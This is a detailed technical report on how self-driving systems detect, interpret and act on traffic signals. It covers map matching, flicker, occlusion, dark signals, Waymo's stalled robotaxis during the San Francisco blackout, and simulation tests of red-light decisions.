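Many developers drive the route in advance and build a high-definition (HD) map that stores the three-dimensional position of every traffic light and the lanes it governs, so the car does not have to work these out from the image. The links between lights and lanes can be written as a table of zeros and ones. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the table used in a common research dataset, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if light or sign *j* governs lane *i*. The maps in the German dataset presented in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) contain such links for all traffic lights and signs.

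When a map identifies the light that applies to the car, the software has to match that light to one of the boxes detected in the image. It works out where the car is, calculates where each mapped light should appear in the image, and looks for it there. In Apollo, the calculated position is not completely reliable, because the car's estimated position, the camera's calibration and the map all contain small errors. Apollo therefore searches a larger region around the expected position, which may contain other lights too.

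If the software misjudges the camera's direction by one degree, a light 100 m away appears about 1.7 m to the side of its expected position. That is a large part of the distance between neighboring signals.

Polley and colleagues (2025) deal with this by matching all the detected lights to mapped lights at once. They draw a ray from the camera through each detected light, measure how far the ray passes from each mapped light, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. They accept a match only if its distance is under 2 m.

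Suppose two lights hang 3 m apart. The car's own light, on the left, is red, and the one on the right is green. An error in the car's estimated position shifts both expected positions 1.8 m to the right. The expected position of the car's own light is now 1.8 m from the red light but only 1.2 m from the green one, so a program that chose the nearest match would conclude that the car has a green light. Matching both lights together to minimize the total distance gives the right answer, because the correct pairing totals 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6 m and the wrong one 4.8 + 1.2 = 6 m.

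But this protection depends on the detector finding both lights. If it misses the red one, only the green light is left to match, and the closest expected position is that of the car's own light, 1.2 m away. That is within the limit, so the software would record a green light for the car's lane, whereas a missed light might otherwise only leave the state unknown. The system does give less weight to a detection whose arrow disagrees with the map, which helps if there is other evidence to outweigh it.

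#### How an out-of-date map hurts

A map shows the intersection as it was when it was surveyed. If a road crew later moves a signal by several meters, the software will not find it where the map places it. A system designed to be cautious stops and keeps waiting, which is a nuisance but does not run a red light. If another light now hangs near the old position, the software may read that one instead.

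A change in the rules can be worse than a change in position. Suppose the city turns a shared lane into a left-turn lane with its own arrow and leaves the old lamps where they are. Every lamp on the map is still in the right place, so checking their positions reveals no error, but the map now links the lane to the wrong light. The car then reads that light with full confidence. If incidents like those in Joppa stop after a map update, the map is a likely cause.

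Relying on maps also limits where a car can drive. A company with robotaxis in a few cities can survey its streets repeatedly. A carmaker whose customers drive anywhere needs either a very large mapping program or software that can work out which light applies to which lane without a detailed map.

### Combining successive images

A camera delivers many images per second, and software that acted on each one separately would brake and accelerate at every momentary error. Developers therefore combine the results over time. Polley and colleagues (2025) take a weighted vote over the last nine detections of each light, giving more weight to confident and recent ones. They ignore any detection older than three seconds. When several lights govern the same movement, they use the one with the highest confidence.

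Other designs also use the order of the colors. In the United States, yellow follows green and precedes red, so a yellow detected straight after a red is probably a mistake, and Apollo changes it back to red. *aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that combines each new observation with the probability that the light has changed since the last one. The rules have to suit the country. German signals, for example, show red and yellow together before green.

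Voting delays the car's response. The Karlsruhe car accepted a change of color only after three to five detections, and the average delay from the change to the software's response was 184 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 2.6 m in that time. The longest delay was 381 milliseconds, for a light that was hard to see and had no second light to back it up.

The benefit of voting across images is easy to overestimate because it shrinks when their errors are correlated. Suppose the software misreads a light in 1% of images. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over three consecutive images, which fails when at least two are wrong, fails about three times in 10,000. If the errors are fully correlated, the same cause spoils all three images or none, so the vote fails once in a hundred times, as often as a single image does.

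Real errors lie somewhere in between, and even a little correlation greatly raises the chance that every image is wrong. If just one error in ten has a lasting cause, all three images are wrong about once in a thousand cases, a thousand times more often than if the errors were independent. Using nine images would hardly help, because the lasting errors would affect all nine.

Errors in consecutive images are likely to be correlated. At 20 images per second, three images span a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h moves less than 1.5 m. The lamp therefore appears at nearly the same size and angle, against the same background. Voting across images removes flicker caused by sensor noise and borderline classifications. It does much less about an arrow shape the network never learned, and nothing about a wrong link in the map, which is the same for every image. So voting helps least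 with assigning lights to lanes, the task that most needs improvement.

A car that takes 20 images a second would collect about 900 while waiting 45 seconds at a red light. If it then sets off on red, and its system combines images sensibly, the cause is more likely to be a lasting error or a fault further down the chain than a random misreading of one or two images.

A second light for the same movement helps more than another image of the first, because it hangs in a different place and often has a different background. The Karlsruhe tests provide a little evidence for this. Polley and colleagues labeled ten minutes of automated driving by hand and found two brief misreadings. Both occurred on turns with only one light, more than 120 m from the signal, when a branch or a post partly covered it.

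Within 120 m, the system identified the light's state correctly 99.33% of the time, and the errors came from delays in recognizing changes. Over 230 minutes of automated driving, the safety driver never had to correct its response to a light. This result is much better than any in the single-image test, and the map and the voting probably explain much of the difference. But it comes from one city with mapped signals and the same research car that collected the group's training images. Ten minutes of labeled driving is also too short to reveal an error that occurs once in a thousand intersections.

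### What the planner receives

Perception software reduces a few million pixels to a few values. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reports whether the light that applies to the car is green, red or absent. It also reports whether there is a stop line, how far away it is and at what angle it crosses the road. The line must lie within 6 m to either side of the car's path and within 30 degrees of perpendicular to it.

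A car must also find the stop line. If it reads the light's color correctly but mistakes the far edge of the crosswalk for the stop line, it will stop too late. Where two intersections are close together, it could match a red light at the first with the stop line at the second, and drive through the first intersection while preparing to stop at the second.

How a car responds to an unclear traffic light depends on what its software reports when it is unsure. The Karlsruhe system treats an unknown state as red if the map shows that a signal governs the route. An early mapping system by Nathaniel Fairfield and Chris Urmson, which Polley and colleagues (2025) also describe, defaulted to yellow. The problem is harder without a map, because the system may have nothing to indicate that a light is ahead. If it misses the light, it reports that none is present, and the planner has no basis for stopping.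 A detector that has found nothing cannot easily distinguish the absence of a light from a light of unknown color, though the two call for opposite responses.

### Networks without an explicit signal state

This description applies only if the software contains a value, such as "red", that an engineer can read. An end-to-end network might not contain one. It may develop an equivalent during training, but it may also learn to rely on things that usually accompany a red light, such as stationary cars ahead or cross traffic. These can be absent when the car is first in line at a quiet intersection.

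Research on such networks has largely neglected traffic lights. Zhang and colleagues found traffic lights or signs in more than half of the scenes in two widely used datasets, but note that most public datasets lack structured labels for them. Supplying the light's state explicitly seems to help. *DriveZero* (2026) gave a learned planner an extra input that marked each stretch of road as red, yellow, green or unknown, and the planner's scores rose in all six test settings. But the scores don't count red-light violations, so the gain reflects better driving in general.

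The traffic light on the driver's screen can disagree with the planned path because the two may come from separate parts of the network. In a typical design, the network first condenses the camera images into a shared set of internal values. One branch is trained to turn these values into a signal color for the display, and another turns them into a path. Each branch has its own weights, and the path branch never receives the display branch's color. A car may therefore run a red light that its screen shows correctly, or stop correctly while the screen shows the wrong color.

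A modular system's display can also show information that its planner did not use. It may show every light the detector found without marking which one the software assigned to the car. It may also show the result from the latest image while the planner uses a result smoothed over several images. A driver who sees a red light on the screen knows only that some part of the software has classified some light as red.

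Some driving models also display their reasoning in words. *VLADriveBench* (2026) compares the light color these models state with the actual color. One model, ORION, was right about distant red lights every time it mentioned them, but right about only 54% of nearby ones, and it called many of the others green. The size problem would produce the reverse, since a nearby lamp is larger in the image. A newer model, Alpamayo v1.5, was right more than 80% of the time for both red and green lights at every distance tested. A correct statement does not prove that the model based its path on it.

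A complaint that FSD showed the wrong color is therefore weak evidence about why a car moved. NHTSA has asked Tesla to describe any conflicts between what the system indicates to the driver and what it plans to do. Engineers can test whether a network's planned path depends on the light by changing only the lamp's color in the images from a recorded approach and checking whether the path changes.

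## Dark, flashing, hidden and overridden signals

A car's software may detect no traffic light at an intersection because there is no signal there, because a truck is hiding it, or because the signal has lost power. The car should drive on in the first case, slow down and keep looking in the second, and stop and take turns with the cross traffic in the third. But the camera images are much the same in all three cases, because none of them shows a lit lamp.

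Suppose a car without a map approaches 1,000 intersections, of which 300 have signals. It detects a light at 294 of them. At five others, a vehicle or a branch hides the light, and at one the signal is dark. The software therefore finds no light at 706 intersections, 700 of which have no signal. If it always drove on in those cases, it would be right more than 99% of the time, but the other six could be deadly. These numbers are invented, but realistic ones would probably be about as lopsided.

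A map that records every signal removes the 700 harmless cases. The car can then detect that an expected light is missing from the image, but not why. During a power cut the odds change again, because nearly every undetected light in the affected district is dark. The right response to the same image therefore depends on information from other sources.

### Lights hidden by vehicles, foliage and glare

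A driver must stop at a red light even if a truck blocks the view of it. Many US states don't enforce a signal that an ordinarily observant person could not have seen. That rule may excuse a driver if the city let a tree grow over the lamps, but it is unlikely to excuse one who followed a truck too closely to see the signal.

How long a truck hides a traffic light from a car behind it depends mostly on the gap between them. If the car's camera is 1.4 m above the road and a truck 4 m tall is 20 m ahead, the line of sight over the truck's rear edge rises 2.6 m in 20 m. The camera therefore cannot see a lamp hanging at 5.5 m until it is about 32 m away. If the lamp is 12 m beyond the stop line, the car then has 20 m in which to stop. From 50 km/h, that takes braking of nearly 5 m/s², about five times as hard as a gentle stop. With a gap of 40 m, the lamp becomes visible 51 m before the stop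 line, and braking of just under 2 m/s² is enough. Dropping back is therefore the best remedy, but the planner has to do it before the car has detected a problem.

Software can also store the light's color from before the truck blocked the view. If every yellow lasts at least three seconds, the usual US minimum, a light that was green less than three seconds ago cannot be red yet, but after that it could be. At 50 km/h, the car covers 42 m in those three seconds. A stored yellow is much less useful, because the light may turn red at any moment.

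Foliage, unlike a truck, stays put, so it affects every car that uses the road. A crew that surveyed the intersection in winter may have had a clear view of a lamp that leaves cover in June. Foliage may also cover only part of the lamp, which changes its apparent shape or dims its color. Partial cover, by a branch or a post, caused both misreadings in the Karlsruhe tests.

Glare hides a lamp by adding light to the image. Suppose the lamp has a brightness of 4 units and the dark housing around it has 1. If a low sun scatters light across the camera lens and adds 20 units to both, the levels become 24 and 21, and the lamp barely stands out. If the glare is stronger still, both areas reach the sensor's maximum, leaving no contrast for software to recover. Sunlight can also reflect out of an unlit lamp and make it seem to be on, so glare can produce a false green as well as hide a red.

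### Lit lamps that look dark

Many LED signals switch on and off too fast for people to notice, often at twice the mains frequency, or 120 times a second in the United States. A camera with a short exposure can photograph the lamp while it is off, so some of the car's images show a dark signal where drivers see an ordinary red light.

The share of dark images is (*t*_off − *t*_exp) / *T*, where *T* is the length of one pulse cycle, *t*_off is how long the lamp is off in each cycle, and *t*_exp is the exposure time. At 120 pulses a second, *T* is 8.3 milliseconds. If the lamp is off for half of each cycle and the camera exposes for 1 millisecond in bright sun, the share is (4.2 − 1) / 8.3, or about 38%.

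Dark images don't always come at random, so combining successive images may not reveal that the lamp is lit. If a lamp pulses 120 times a second and a camera takes exactly 20 images a second, the camera takes one image every six pulses, so if one image catches the lamp off, the next does too. In practice, the camera and lamp slowly drift out of step. If the lamp pulses 120.02 times a second, the timing slips by a fiftieth of a cycle every second, and the lamp can look dark for about 19 seconds on end, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 260 m.

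An exposure longer than the lamp's off period always catches some of its light, but in daylight such a long exposure can overexpose the rest of the scene. Manufacturers therefore sell sensors that expose some less sensitive pixels for longer. Another remedy is to vary the interval between images slightly so that they don't keep coinciding with the lamp's off periods.

Flicker matters most if it makes the car mistake a working signal for a dead one. The car would then stop, wait for a gap as if at a stop sign, and enter on red. This resembles the FSD complaints in which a car stopped correctly and then moved off. But nothing in NHTSA's opening documents points to flicker, and a car following stop-sign rules would be unlikely to wait 45 seconds unless cross traffic kept it there.

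### Cameras that are themselves degraded

Fog, dust, a dirty lens or a low sun can impair the whole image. The law generally expects drivers to slow down when they cannot see well, so software has to detect when its view has deteriorated. This is harder than detecting a truck that blocks a light, because haze may remove the light along with most signs that anything is missing, leaving what looks like an empty road.

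Tesla's FSD relies exclusively on cameras, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed preliminary evaluation PE24031 on March 18, 2026. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA identified nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver to the cameras' poor performance, until immediately before impact.

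Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings don't directly concern traffic lights, but a vehicle ahead usually appears far larger in the image than a lamp a few pixels wide, so a camera too impaired to detect the vehicle would probably miss the lamp too.

Tesla began work on an update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. The agency thinks the count may be too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labeling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged.

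NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is not a finding that a defect exists. But the evidence already suggests a limit to what a car's default behavior can do, because a rule such as "slow down if the view is poor" doesn't help when the software doesn't detect the poor view.

### Dark, flashing and faulty signals

Most US states require drivers to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. A flashing red means the same as a stop sign, and a flashing yellow allows drivers to proceed with caution. These rules are easy to program, but it is hard for an automated car to recognize when they apply.

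At night, a camera may not detect a dark signal. By day it can capture the unlit housing, and a detector trained to recognize housings can report a signal that is off. Lidar cannot read colors, but it can help distinguish a dark signal from a blocked one. If its laser pulses bounce off something well short of the lamp's mapped position, a vehicle is probably in the way. If they bounce off the housing and the camera detects no light, the signal is dark or flickering. A car with only cameras and no detailed map has to make this distinction from the image.

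No single image can show that a light is flashing. A typical signal flashes about once a second and is lit for roughly half the time. At 20 images a second, a vote over nine consecutive images spans 0.4 seconds, so it can fall entirely within one flash or the gap between two. The software may report steady red, then nothing, then steady red again. If it settles on steady red, the car stops and waits for a green light that won't come. If it settles on a dark signal, the car does roughly the right thing at a flashing red but stops needlessly at a flashing yellow, where the drivers behind don't expect it to.

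A car also can't infer much about the signals on the other approaches from its own flashing light. Engineers often set the main road to flashing yellow and the side road to flashing red. A car on the side road that assumed an all-way stop would pull out in front of traffic that has no duty to stop.

The most dangerous fault is a single dead red lamp on a signal that otherwise works. During the red phase, the signal looks dark to approaching cars while the cross street has a green. A car that treats the intersection as an all-way stop will stop, then drive into cross traffic moving at full speed. The fault can be recognized because the signal was green or yellow a moment before, and a second signal for the same movement may still show red. Cross traffic that never stops is a further hint. Human drivers can make the same mistake, but they have usually seen the rest of the cycle and know that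 the power is on.

### What each default costs

A car that cannot determine which situation it is in needs a default action. Possible defaults include proceeding, treating the intersection as an all-way stop, and stopping to request help from a person at the company.

| Actual situation | Proceed | All-way stop | Stop and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal, and the car has priority | Correct | Needless stop; the car behind may hit it | Needless stop that lasts until someone answers |
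| Working signal, hidden, showing green | Correct, by luck | Needless stop at a green light | Blocks a moving lane |
| Working signal, hidden, showing red | Enters on red at speed | Stops, but may then enter on red | Stays put unless the helper is wrong |
| Dark signal | Enters at speed without yielding | Correct | Safe, but blocks the road if the answer is slow |

Proceeding does the most harm when it is wrong, because the car meets cross traffic at full speed. It is still the only tolerable default for a car without a map. In the example above, such a car would otherwise make 700 needless stops to guard against six dangerous entries. A car with a reliable map avoids those 700 stops, so caution causes it little delay.

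An all-way stop also gives the car more time to see the signal, an advantage the table doesn't show. During the stop, the truck ahead may move out of the way, or the camera may capture a flickering lamp when it is lit. The car should look again before it decides that the signal is not working.

Asking for help does the least harm at any one intersection. Its weakness shows when many cars need help at once.

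### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark across the city, and the outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees the service, that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

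Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for an answer. The company says it adopted these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they worked during smaller outages.

They worked at the start of this outage too. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that the trouble grew as the outage continued into the evening. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that the robotaxis at first stopped at dark intersections and then continued their trips, until the growing number of confirmation requests overloaded the remote staff. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days after the blackout, says that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests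 created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion on already jammed streets.

A backlog can form even when there are enough workers for the average load, because requests can arrive in bursts. If all 7,000 crossings fell within those 11 hours, they came at about 11 a minute. If each had needed a minute of a worker's attention, 11 workers would have kept up on average. But if a team can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour 150 cars are waiting, the last of them for seven and a half minutes, and the team needs a long quiet spell to catch up. Stalled cars may also hold up other robotaxis, which then need help of their own.

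City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is about two for each car in the area, or more than one for every five dark signals crossed. Some of the stops may have had other causes, and a single car may account for several. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that supervisors watched video of fire trucks and city buses stuck behind Waymos.

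The city had asked residents to stay off the streets, and Waymo paused its service in the area. The company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

#### How much harm the stalled cars did

Waymo says the outage was the main cause of the gridlock, which is plausible with signals dark across a third of the city. The company has described its cars' crossings as successful but has not defined the word. If it means only that no collision occurred, it does not show how well the cars took turns. Still, thousands of crossings are a substantial test of the four-way-stop rule. No source on the blackout describes a Waymo entering a dark intersection dangerously, and the documented harm came from cars that remained stopped.

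At the state commission's conference on January 9, 2026, a Waymo representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) notes that the representative largely repeated the company's earlier explanation. San Francisco's emergency, fire and police departments told the commission about three events in which automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response. They also described long waits for 911 dispatchers and acknowledged that the city's records were incomplete.

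Waymo apologized at a hearing of the city's supervisors in March. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, the surge in requests had also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders. The company and the city agreed that police and firefighters had to move disabled robotaxis too often.

#### The critics and the software change

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, who directs a center at George Mason University, argued that the outage shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

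In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car that needs remote help to reach a safe state is Level 4. If a car pauses in an active lane to wait for an answer, in a way that a human driver would not, Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. He has pressed for a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stop. His argument is strong for the cars that blocked traffic, regardless of how well they handled other intersections.

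Before Waymo explained the delays, Smith also suspected that its way of sorting and assigning requests had made them worse than a staff shortage alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which workers freed them mattered. Software that treats each car as independent may answer the oldest request first, even if that car cannot move until the one in front does. Smith also raised the possibility that a wider communications failure had cut the cars off from help altogether. Waymo blamed the backlog, but hiring more remote workers would not help in an earthquake that also brought down the phone networks.

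Waymo's remedy was an update that gives its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". On an ordinary day, when a single signal appears dark, the car may have misread a working signal or the red lamp may have failed, so checking is worthwhile. During a reported outage in the district, a signal that appears dark almost certainly has no power.

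With fewer remote checks, the car's own judgment has to be better. If cars made an error that a remote worker would have caught at one crossing in a thousand, a day like December 20 would include about seven such errors. An outage map can also be out of date. If power returns to a block before the map is updated, a car that expects dark signals must still notice and obey a red one.

### Signals overridden by a police officer

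Police officers also directed traffic by hand during the blackout, and the four-way-stop rule no longer applied at the intersections they controlled. An officer's directions override the signal whether it is dark, red or green, so a driver may go through a red light when waved on and must wait at a green when told to stop.

When a person directs traffic, the software has to follow someone who can stand anywhere instead of a lamp in a known position. The car has to detect the person, decide whether he or she has authority, read the gesture, and work out which lane it is meant for. A raised palm facing the car may mean stop, while the same arm seen from the side may be meant for someone else. The car also has to remember the instruction, because an officer may raise a hand for two seconds and then turn away, and drivers are supposed to stay where they are. A red lamp stays lit for as long as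 drivers must stop.

Waymo's cars have mishandled manual traffic control in at least one collision, and one of the two recalls the company filed on November 19, 2026 addresses the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the entire fleet.

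This resembles the problem of the hidden lamp. The car obeyed the officer while it could detect them. It then seems to have treated the order as lapsed once detection failed, although Waymo's brief public description doesn't establish this. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing bus assumes that the officer is still there. Software needs an explicit memory of the officer's order and a rule for when that memory expires. This rule is harder to write than the one for a remembered green light because an officer's order has no fixed duration.

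Waymo completed the software update on November 6, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. The public record doesn't yet show how well the update works. An earlier Waymo fix is a reason for some caution. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into robotaxis that passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and most of those violations came after the company said it had deployed a fix.

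In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan raises a harder case, in which the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer. One answer is to treat signals to stop differently from signals to go, because obeying a false order to stop usually delays the car by a few seconds, while obeying a false order to go makes it run a red light. A cautiously designed car would therefore stop for almost anyone who signals it to, and proceed on red only for a person it recognizes with high confidence as an officer or other authorized traffic controller. However, any prankster could still hold up a robotaxi, and the car would be slow to respond to a real officer in a raincoat at night.

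Hogan argues that driving is social behavior as well as a matter of rules. Manual traffic control is a good example, and it also complicates the definition of a violation. A car that crosses on red because an officer waved it through has done nothing wrong, while one that moves off on green against an officer's raised hand may be as dangerous as one that runs a red light. A test that compares only the light's color with the car's position would score both cars incorrectly.

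## When to stop and when to go

A car that has read a traffic light correctly must still decide whether to stop or go. If the light is a steady red in the distance, the planner only has to stop the car at the line. The decision is harder when a green light turns yellow as the car approaches, or when a stopped car must work out whether it may go.

### Stopping for a yellow light

When the light turns yellow, a car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. It covers *v*·*t* during the reaction time *t*, before the brakes act, and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking at rate *a*. If it keeps its speed, it covers *v*·*y* during a yellow of *y* seconds.

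At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of 1 second and moderate braking of 3 m/s², a car needs 13.9 + 32.2 = 46 m to stop. In 3 seconds of yellow it covers 42 m. A car that is 44 m from the line when the light changes can therefore neither stop with moderate braking nor reach the line before red. Traffic engineers call the stretch where this happens, here about 4 m long, the dilemma zone.

The band grows quickly with speed, because braking distance rises with the square of the speed and the distance covered during yellow does not:

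| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance covered in 3 s of yellow | Yellow needed to remove the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 20 m | 25 m | 2.4 s |
| 50 km/h | 46 m | 42 m | 3.3 s |
| 70 km/h | 82 m | 58 m | 4.2 s |

At 30 km/h there is no band. A car between 20 and 25 m from the line can do either.

Engineers remove the band by making the yellow long enough. The car must be able to cover at least its stopping distance during the yellow, so *v*·*y* ≥ *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*), and dividing by *v* gives *y* ≥ *t* + *v*/(2*a*). US engineers commonly use a formula of this form, with a correction for slopes. The formula removes the band only for drivers who match its assumptions. If a 3.3-second yellow is just long enough for cars at 50 km/h, a driver doing 60 km/h faces a band of about 8 m. A wet or downhill road has a similar effect because it reduces the braking rate.

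Software should need this protection less than people do. In the 50 km/h example, the band disappears for any car that reacts in less than about 0.7 seconds. The Karlsruhe research car took 0.18 seconds on average to register a change of color, although the planner and the brakes add further delay. The band also disappears if the car brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead of 3. That is far from an emergency stop, but it is firmer than passengers like, and a human driver close behind may not react in time. At ordinary city speeds, then, an automated car that enters just after the light turns red has usually done so because of a poor decision, not because the signal left it no choice.

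### What the car does not know about the yellow

The length of the yellow varies from one signal to another, and few signals broadcast it. A car that detects the change can time the yellow, but it doesn't know when the yellow will end. If the car is 50 m from the stop line and travelling at 50 km/h, it will reach the line in 3.6 seconds. That is soon enough if the yellow lasts 4 seconds, but if it lasts 3, the car crosses the line 0.6 seconds after the light turns red.

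The car can avoid guessing how much yellow remains by stopping whenever moderate braking is enough. If the signal is timed properly, every car too close to stop has enough yellow left to reach the line. The car loses some time by stopping for a few yellows it could have made, and drivers behind may not expect it to stop. To avoid those stops, a developer has to let the planner estimate the remaining yellow. The 2023 recall of FSD Beta for driving through stale yellows concerned this kind of behavior.

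A car that first detects the light partway through the yellow has to guess how much yellow time is left, whatever rule it uses to decide whether to stop. Suppose a truck turns off and reveals a yellow light 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car will reach the line in 2.2 seconds. If the yellow has just begun, it will arrive in time, but if a 3-second yellow is already half over, it will enter about 0.7 seconds after the light turns red. To stop within 30 m after a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it would have to brake at 3.7 m/s². Stopping is probably the better choice unless another vehicle is close behind, because a needless stop delays the car by one signal cycle, while a late entry uses up the all-red interval that protects other road users.

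### Tests at the moment of change

Researchers in China and France built a series of tests around this decision, using a method they call critical configuration testing, or CCTest. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) applied it to four modular systems: Baidu's Apollo, the open-source Autoware, and the autopilots built into two driving simulators, Carla and LGSVL.

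Long simulated drives rarely put a car in the hardest position, so the researchers create that position directly. In the traffic-light test, they place the car exactly its braking distance from the intersection, the last point where it can still stop. The light turns yellow one time step later. The yellow lasts 3 seconds, and an all-red interval of 2 seconds follows. The researchers also place a stationary vehicle beyond the intersection and vary its distance from the exit.

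The car may go only if it meets these conditions:

- It reaches the line before the yellow ends: *T*(*x*) ≤ *y*.
- It clears the intersection before the cross street gets its green: *T*(*x* + *w*) ≤ *y* + *r*.
- It can then stop before it hits the stationary vehicle.

Here *T* is the time the car needs to cover a distance while accelerating, *x* is its distance from the intersection, *w* is the width of the intersection and *r* is the all-red interval. Otherwise the car must stop, which its starting position always allows. Every test therefore has a safe solution, and any failure is the system's fault. By contrast, many simulated tests include crashes that no driver could have avoided.

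The researchers then check each run against four safety properties. Two vehicles must not be in the intersection at once. The car must not stop inside the intersection, enter it on red, or still be in it when the cross street has a green light. Only entering on red is red-light running, but breaking the last rule can be just as dangerous.

According to the published figures for Apollo, a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) needs 17.3 m to stop. If it goes instead from that distance, it reaches the line after about 1.6 seconds and clears a 24 m intersection after about 3.3, well within the 5 seconds available, so it may stop or go if the road beyond is free. From a standstill at the line, it takes about 5.4 seconds to cover the 24 m. A stationary Apollo car whose light has just turned yellow should therefore stay where it is, even though it could legally enter in most US states.

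Apollo's figures also suggest why a planner should not reconsider its decision too freely. When Apollo brakes from 20 m/s, it has slowed to 15 m/s with 20.4 m left to the line, and it stops in time. But if it starts braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 m to stop, because it builds up braking force gradually. A planner that recalculated its stopping distance mid-stop as if the brakes were still off would calculate that it was 11 m short. It might then abandon the stop and accelerate toward a light about to turn red. The example is hypothetical, but any planner that makes a new decision many times a second has to account for what the car is already doing.

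#### Modular systems

In the comparison the group published the following year, Apollo, Autoware and Carla's autopilot behaved safely in most of the traffic-light cases, but LGSVL's autopilot did not. A car can fail this test without entering on red, by entering legally and leaving too late.

The LGSVL result is still informative because misread lights cannot explain the modular systems' failures. The simulator gave these systems the state of the world directly, so they didn't have to find the light in a camera image. LGSVL's autopilot is part of a simulator, not a commercial driving system, which limits what the result can show about cars on the road. But it does show that a hand-programmed planner, kept separate from perception, doesn't guarantee a correct decision at a traffic light.

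Apollo made a comparable mistake in a test without a traffic light. Li and colleagues had it wait at a standstill to merge onto a main road while another car approached from 90 m away, which left enough time to merge safely. In many runs, Apollo instead set off just as the other car reached the merging point, and hit its side. It waited safely when the other car started 85 m away and merged safely when it started 95 m away, so random testing could easily have missed the error. Apollo is a modular system, so this result weakens any claim that only learned driving policies set off from a standstill at the wrong moment.

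#### End-to-end systems

The group then tested four end-to-end research systems in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), using the same yellow and all-red times and an intersection 20 m wide. The cars started either at rest or at 4 m/s (14 km/h) because the systems are slow. The fastest, MILE and LMDrive, reach only 6.5 m/s. The group ran each case five times because the same situation could produce different behavior.

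They also observed what the cars did when the light was already red, and ran the systems on four sets of longer simulated routes with ordinary traffic. The table combines the results.

| System | Light turns yellow, car at rest | Light turns yellow, car at 4 m/s | Light already red | Red-light violations per km on the longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | Cleared in time unless a vehicle stood within 3 m of the exit | Cleared in time | Crossed | 0.11 to 0.69 |
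| MILE | Often cleared in time, sometimes too late | Cleared in time unless a vehicle stood at the exit | Crossed | Up to 1.71 |
| Transfuser | Stayed put | Stopped | No result given | 0 to 0.21 |
| LMDrive | Never cleared in time | Turned right instead of going straight | Crossed, or turned right | Up to 2.89 |

InterFuser and MILE both drove through a plain red light, from rest and at 4 m/s, even though InterFuser looked like the best of the four in the yellow-light test and MILE looked acceptable. Li and colleagues conclude that the good yellow-light results may have come from a policy that ignores red lights. Going is often safe when the light has just turned yellow, so a car that always goes will often pass the test, and one that always stops will pass too. Transfuser stopped every time, but at its top speed of 4 m/s it could not have cleared the intersection within 5 seconds anyway.

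The failures on red are therefore simpler than those the test was designed to find. On the longer routes, most violations happened after the light had been red for a while, not because a system misjudged a yellow by a few tenths of a second. MILE's worst rate, 1.71 violations per kilometer, is far higher than we would expect from a human driver.

On the longer routes, InterFuser was overcautious and usually stopped in the middle of the road well before a red light, sometimes for several cycles. But when the researchers started it at the edge of the intersection, it crossed on red. This may be because its response to a red light depends on where it is, and its training rarely covered a car already at the line. The published results don't test this.

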